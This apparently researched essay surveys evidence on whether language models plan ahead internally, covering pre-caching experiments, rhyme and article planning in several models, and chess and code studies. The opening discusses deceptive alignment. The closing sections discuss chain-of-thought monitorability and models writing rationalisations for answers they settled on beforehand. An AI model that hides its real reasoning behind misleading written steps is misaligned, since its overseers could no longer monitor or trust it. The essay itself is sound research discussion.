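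Christiano argued that a tuned model predicts the next token of a highly rated answer, while GPT predicts the next token of a text whose author often had some aim, so both learn from text that someone selected or wrote for its effects. He added that deceptive alignment is dangerous when a model has a goal that extends well past the current answer, not when it merely cares how that answer ends. A model with such a goal could have the same strategic reasons to predict tokens well as to earn high ratings. A critic replied that a model rewarded for winning a game would find moves that no human plays. Christiano agreed, but said this did not establish that a model would have those longer-term goals.

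### Measuring pre-caching

Some of janus's informal experiments at the company Conjecture examined how much a model computes at one position for the benefit of later ones, by blocking the gradients that run from later positions to earlier ones. This reduced performance minimally in a model with 117 million parameters and more in larger models of up to 1.5 billion, but janus had no figures to share.

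*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) reports measurements and distinguishes two reasons why a model's internal state at one position might help at later ones. Under pre-caching, the model computes features that are useless now but will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help now happen to help later as well.

To separate the two, they treat the parameters at each position as if they were separate copies, θ₁ to θₙ. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the full gradient is the sum of the terms

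∇_θᵢ ℓⱼ, for every pair with i ≤ j

The terms with i = j adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction at that same position. The terms with i < j adjust it to improve a later prediction, and they are the training signal for pre-caching. "Myopic descent" drops the i < j terms. Later positions can still read earlier results, but training no longer adjusts those results to improve later predictions. The difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training, called the "myopia gap", measures how much pre-caching helps.

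They first built a task that demands pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x. With probability p it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions, and otherwise it only has to return x. A small two-layer transformer does this best by computing each sine when the number arrives, before it is needed, and adding the sines up later. Without pre-caching, it has to compute ten sines at once.

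| Loss | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic descent | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26, so myopic descent learned little or nothing. Wu and colleagues also found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model's internal state after the first layer, using simple linear readouts. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even at p = 0.01, where a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed.

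The gap was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic descent. A model that saw only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but did worse later.

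They also trained a network that read the ordinary model's past states but optimized only its own current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02 per token.

In Pythia, a family of open language models, the gap grew with model size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This fits janus's account, but the evidence is harder to interpret than for GPT-2 because Wu and colleagues started from finished Pythia models and trained them further on 10 million short sequences. The larger models may have relied more on pre-caching from their original training and had too little new data to adapt to losing it. Or they may have kept some of it, which would make the measured gap too small. The sequences were also limited to 64 tokens, which leaves out anything a model might prepare for a later page.

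None of these figures measures the lookahead that Maxwell had in mind. A model that works out a rhyme for "old" after "Cheddar is" lowers its loss on the very next word, and myopic descent keeps the gradient that reinforces this. A model trained with myopic descent could still run a complete beam search inside each forward pass. Pre-caching doesn't require search, because a model can recall the Eiffel Tower's location while processing "Tower" without comparing possible continuations.

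## Do trained language models plan ahead?

As a transformer processes a text, each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict some fact from these activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model hasn't necessarily planned a word just because a probe can predict it before the model writes it. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model needs no plan. Probes can also decode information that the model never uses.

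Hanna and Ameisen repeated an earlier experiment on short stories, in which each prompt gave a first sentence and asked for a second one that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced those activations, at every layer, with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the activations had held a plan, the story should have switched to the other animal. It did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal stayed the same.

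They therefore require interventions to show that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). Suppose a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" and already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model planned forward. It probably didn't plan backward, because it can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

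Backward planning is closer than pre-caching to Maxwell's lookahead, in which a likely later word changes the prediction of the current one. The pre-caching that Wu and colleagues measured only stores features for later use.

### Rhyming couplets

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They approximated part of the network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognizable concept, and traced which ones led to each output. Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of that second line.

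The "rabbit" features also promoted features that tend to precede phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit", so the planned word affected both the ending and the words before it. They also inserted plans by activating features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, even where it didn't rhyme.

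Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not have planned in the others, or their tools may have missed the plan. They also chose to present cases where their method worked, which they estimate happened for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

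Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", apparently without planning the rhyme. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The model seems to have improvised at that point, combining the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to".

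Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took first lines ending in one of ten rhyme sounds and, for each sound, averaged the activations near the end of the line. The difference between two averages gave them a "steering vector", which they added at a single token to push the model from one sound to the other. One first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

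To check whether the words before the rhyme led up to it, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing last word. Every model picked a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. After steering, the models picked the new sound at about the same rate. This is good evidence of backward planning, though subject matter may explain part of the result. Lines that rhyme on "-ight" are probably often about darkness, which makes "night" a likely ending whether or not the model planned the sound.

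The models usually planned a sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues steered them towards "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Nainani and colleagues looked for a plan for "habit" in Gemma-2-2B, but a small model could plan for a rhyme sound without showing a plan for that word.

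Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger ones wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. Replacing the features for that sound with those for another made the 8B and 14B models rhyme on the new sound about 40% of the time, so these models did plan forward.

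To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, then had the steered model complete each. If the line written under steering led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often there, but it did so about equally often with both lines. The larger models did show some signs of planning short phrases, such as "in the night".

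Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new sound while it chose its last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the second line's earlier words. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so the only remaining clues were in the second. They also counted anything above chance as evidence, whereas Hanna and Ameisen looked for a clear advantage. Both results are compatible with models that lean slightly towards a rhyme as they write but don't build the whole line around it.

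### Where the rhyme information sits

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested which token a model relies on for the rhyme. They ran the model on two versions of a first line, for example one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied the activations at one token from one run into the other. The table shows the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they copied the activations at all layers at once.

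| Model | Copying at the rhyme word | Copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B moved the information to the line break. Copying the activations from a single layer there, layer 33, redirected 63% of its rhymes. This figure is rough, because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% among them. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept using the information at the rhyme word. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in these models too, but changing the activations there had almost no effect.

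These results largely agree with those of Maar and colleagues, who could steer every model at the rhyme word but saw a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2. They also measured only the final rhyme, so their experiment doesn't show whether the models chose the earlier words to suit it. A model that keeps attending to "fright" could still do so.

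### "A" or "an"

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded which article came next. All five models from 0.6B to 14B got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but only the 14B model did so for "an". The two smallest always chose "a", although they could often name the right noun once they had the right article. In a similar test with numbers, small models worked out that one dog remained but wrote "there are 1 dog".

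In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold where a model had failed made "an" more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. This effect became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed. That suggests the noun features act mainly through separate features for choosing an article, rather than raising the probability of "an" directly because the two words often occur together.

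So the 14B model plans backward, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it searches, because each description points to a single noun. The model seems to retrieve that noun and match the article to it.

Maar and colleagues used questions whose answers came in pairs, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered the model at the end of the question. This affected article choice in all 23 of their models. Steering towards "heart", for example, produced more uses of "a" and fewer of "an". The small Qwen-3 models' failures don't contradict this, because Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model chooses the right article without steering, and steering can reveal a connection that is too weak to determine the output by itself.

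The steering vector might also carry information about the article, not just the noun. Maar and colleagues examined a similar possibility in Gemma3 27B by asking how many keys remain when 4 out of 7 are lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93% of cases and answer "1" in 58%. When they supplied "is" without steering, the model never answered "1", so the vector must have carried something about the number as well as the verb.

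Maxwell's argument was about next-token prediction alone, while many of these models also had later training. But the Qwen-3 base models, which hadn't been tuned to follow instructions, were slightly better at choosing "an" than the tuned versions. Maar and colleagues also found their effects in base models, though tuning generally made them stronger. Next-token training appears to be enough to produce this kind of lookahead.

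### Code and chess

Gemma-2-2B improvised its rhyme but sometimes planned when writing code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave neither label to the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required the index "1". A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that made room for the index, several tokens before the index itself. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

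The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for two continuations, one leading to the right formula and the other to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong continuation, the model wrote the correct program. They concluded that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The planning tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

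Some of the earlier evidence of learned lookahead came from chess, Maxwell's other example. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. According to a summary by Nainani and colleagues, Jenner's team found representations of the best moves up to three plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that its internal states encoded the sequence of pushes needed for a solution.

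Lookahead can therefore arise inside a network through training, as Maxwell supposed. But three plies is far fewer than the eleven in Maxwell's chess problem. These networks also learned by playing, where thinking ahead directly improves the outcome. Each plays only one game, so neither finding shows that lookahead learned in one domain carries over to another.

### One search or many routines?

Maxwell feared that a model would develop a general search it could reuse for other purposes. Hanna and Ameisen found no such mechanism in Qwen-3. In successful cases, features for a planned word often activated other features that prepared for it, but the preparation differed by task. The 14B model could do this when choosing articles but hardly at all when writing couplets. They describe the result as "piecemeal planning abilities" and suggest that models first learn to plan where planning is common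 and reduces the loss most.

Work by Maar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They identified two attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) that carry the rhyme to later words in Gemma2 9B. Changing only these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions, and another head mattered more for that task.

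Hanna and Ameisen suspect that backward planning is demanding because a model has to learn separately, for each kind of context, how to prepare for a later word. If so, a general mechanism saves fewer parameters than Maxwell thought, and gradient descent is less likely to find one. The routines Hanna and Ameisen describe are closer to the learned heuristics that worried Maxwell less.

None of this rules out search. Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, which resembles the start of a beam search of width two. Lindsey and colleagues showed that the candidates affect the line, but they didn't show that Haiku works out a line for each and compares them. Experiments that look for a planned word could also miss a search that finished before the word appeared. Separate routines might matter for safety too, if training produced enough of them in the wrong domains.

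### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

Teacher forcing may be one reason planning is so limited. Hanna and Ameisen take this suggestion from Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant" during training, the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the error doesn't affect the text that follows. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its mistakes.

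Evidence from 2026 suggests that this doesn't stop better predictors from doing more work internally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without written steps.

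The two findings are compatible. Teacher forcing can weaken the pressure to plan without removing it, and Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models start planning only after training has exhausted simpler ways to reduce the loss. When a model's loss is very low, more of those simpler ways have been used up. This supports Maxwell's view that training for better prediction also encourages more complex internal computation.

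But reasoning without written steps isn't necessarily search. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing "Texas" and then "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". It had combined two facts internally, which doesn't require comparing alternatives.

Changes in architecture may also matter. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, which weakens the 2020 objection that GPT-3 could not easily extend a short lookahead because each layer has separate parameters. draganover notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design and argues that such changes can further improve reasoning without written steps.

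None of these experiments tested GPT-4, so they can't settle Maxwell's guess that it would either fail to plan story endings or develop internal lookahead. His guess also left out the possibility that a model could plan in writing. It can draft several endings, choose one, write an outline, and consult the outline while telling the story. Each forward pass then only has to use the written plan, and the model can compare alternatives over thousands of tokens instead of within its layers.

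A model that writes out a plan may also have another plan that people can't read. Maar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote explanations that justified it. In such cases a model may have settled on the answer before writing the reasoning, which would be a form of backward planning. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.
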